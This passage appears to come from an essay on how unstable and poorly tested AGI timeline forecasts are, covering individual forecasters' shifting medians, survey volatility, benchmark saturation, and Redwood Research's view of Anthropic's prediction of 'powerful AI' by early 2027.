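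Over a longer period, Kokotajlo's dates look steadier. His median for AGI was roughly 2070 in 2018 and 2050 in early 2020. In November 2020 he gave an even chance that AI would pass a "point of no return" by 2030, and his medians stayed between 2027 and 2030 for the next five years. The milestones differ, but his date didn't move later as the years passed, unlike those of many AI forecasters. Lifland's median fell from 2060 in 2021 to 2032 at the end of 2024, partly because he had badly underestimated progress on MATH.

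Large surveys are no more stable. Sarma and colleagues report that between AI Impacts' 2022 and 2023 surveys, the median date for machines that outperform people at every task moved 13 years earlier, from 2060 to 2047. The date for full automation of labour moved by 48 years. Rewording a question can move the answer by 10 to 15 years, even when the definition stays the same.

The 2026 revisions were in a sensible direction, since AI had improved faster than the models predicted, but the size of the revisions suggests that the models were weak. If a model had identified what AI needs to automate research, one company's results wouldn't have moved its forecast by three years in three months.

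### Why the record is so thin

Testing a forecaster's probabilities requires many predictions with known outcomes. If someone gives each of a hundred events a 70% chance, about 70 of them should happen. The first AI that can do most human work will arrive only once, so nobody can test forecasts of it this way. Sarma and colleagues list the lack of resolved forecasts as a basic weakness of the field.

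They also describe problems with the evidence that forecasters use in the meantime. AI models often reach the maximum score on leading benchmarks within two years, and they may have seen the questions in training. Hardly any outsiders test the influential forecasting models, as they do climate models or economic projections. Forecasts may also affect what they predict, for example if a prediction of imminent AGI persuades investors to buy more chips.

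Surveys, prediction markets and compute models have all moved towards earlier dates, which the review presents as encouraging. These methods are less independent than the review assumes. Survey respondents see the same new AI models as everyone else, many people who bet on AGI have read the compute models, and the modellers adjust their inputs after reading each other's work.

*Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (2026) began as an attempt to forecast AI milestones and became an audit of the data. It found that few AI models have results on the same set of tests, which makes it hard to follow several abilities over time. When a test becomes too easy, forecasters have to connect its scores to those of a harder one, which adds error. Much of the data also comes from a few sources, so a mistake in one can affect many forecasts.

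Forecasters could improve the record by publishing precise predictions for the years before their main date. In *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, Redwood Research credits Anthropic for predicting "powerful AI" by early 2027, but wishes the company had defined the term better and made intermediate predictions. Amodei has described powerful AI as smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields. The prediction is one of the first forecasts of broadly human-level AI from a leading company that outsiders will soon be able to score. Redwood Research expects it to prove false by mid-2027.
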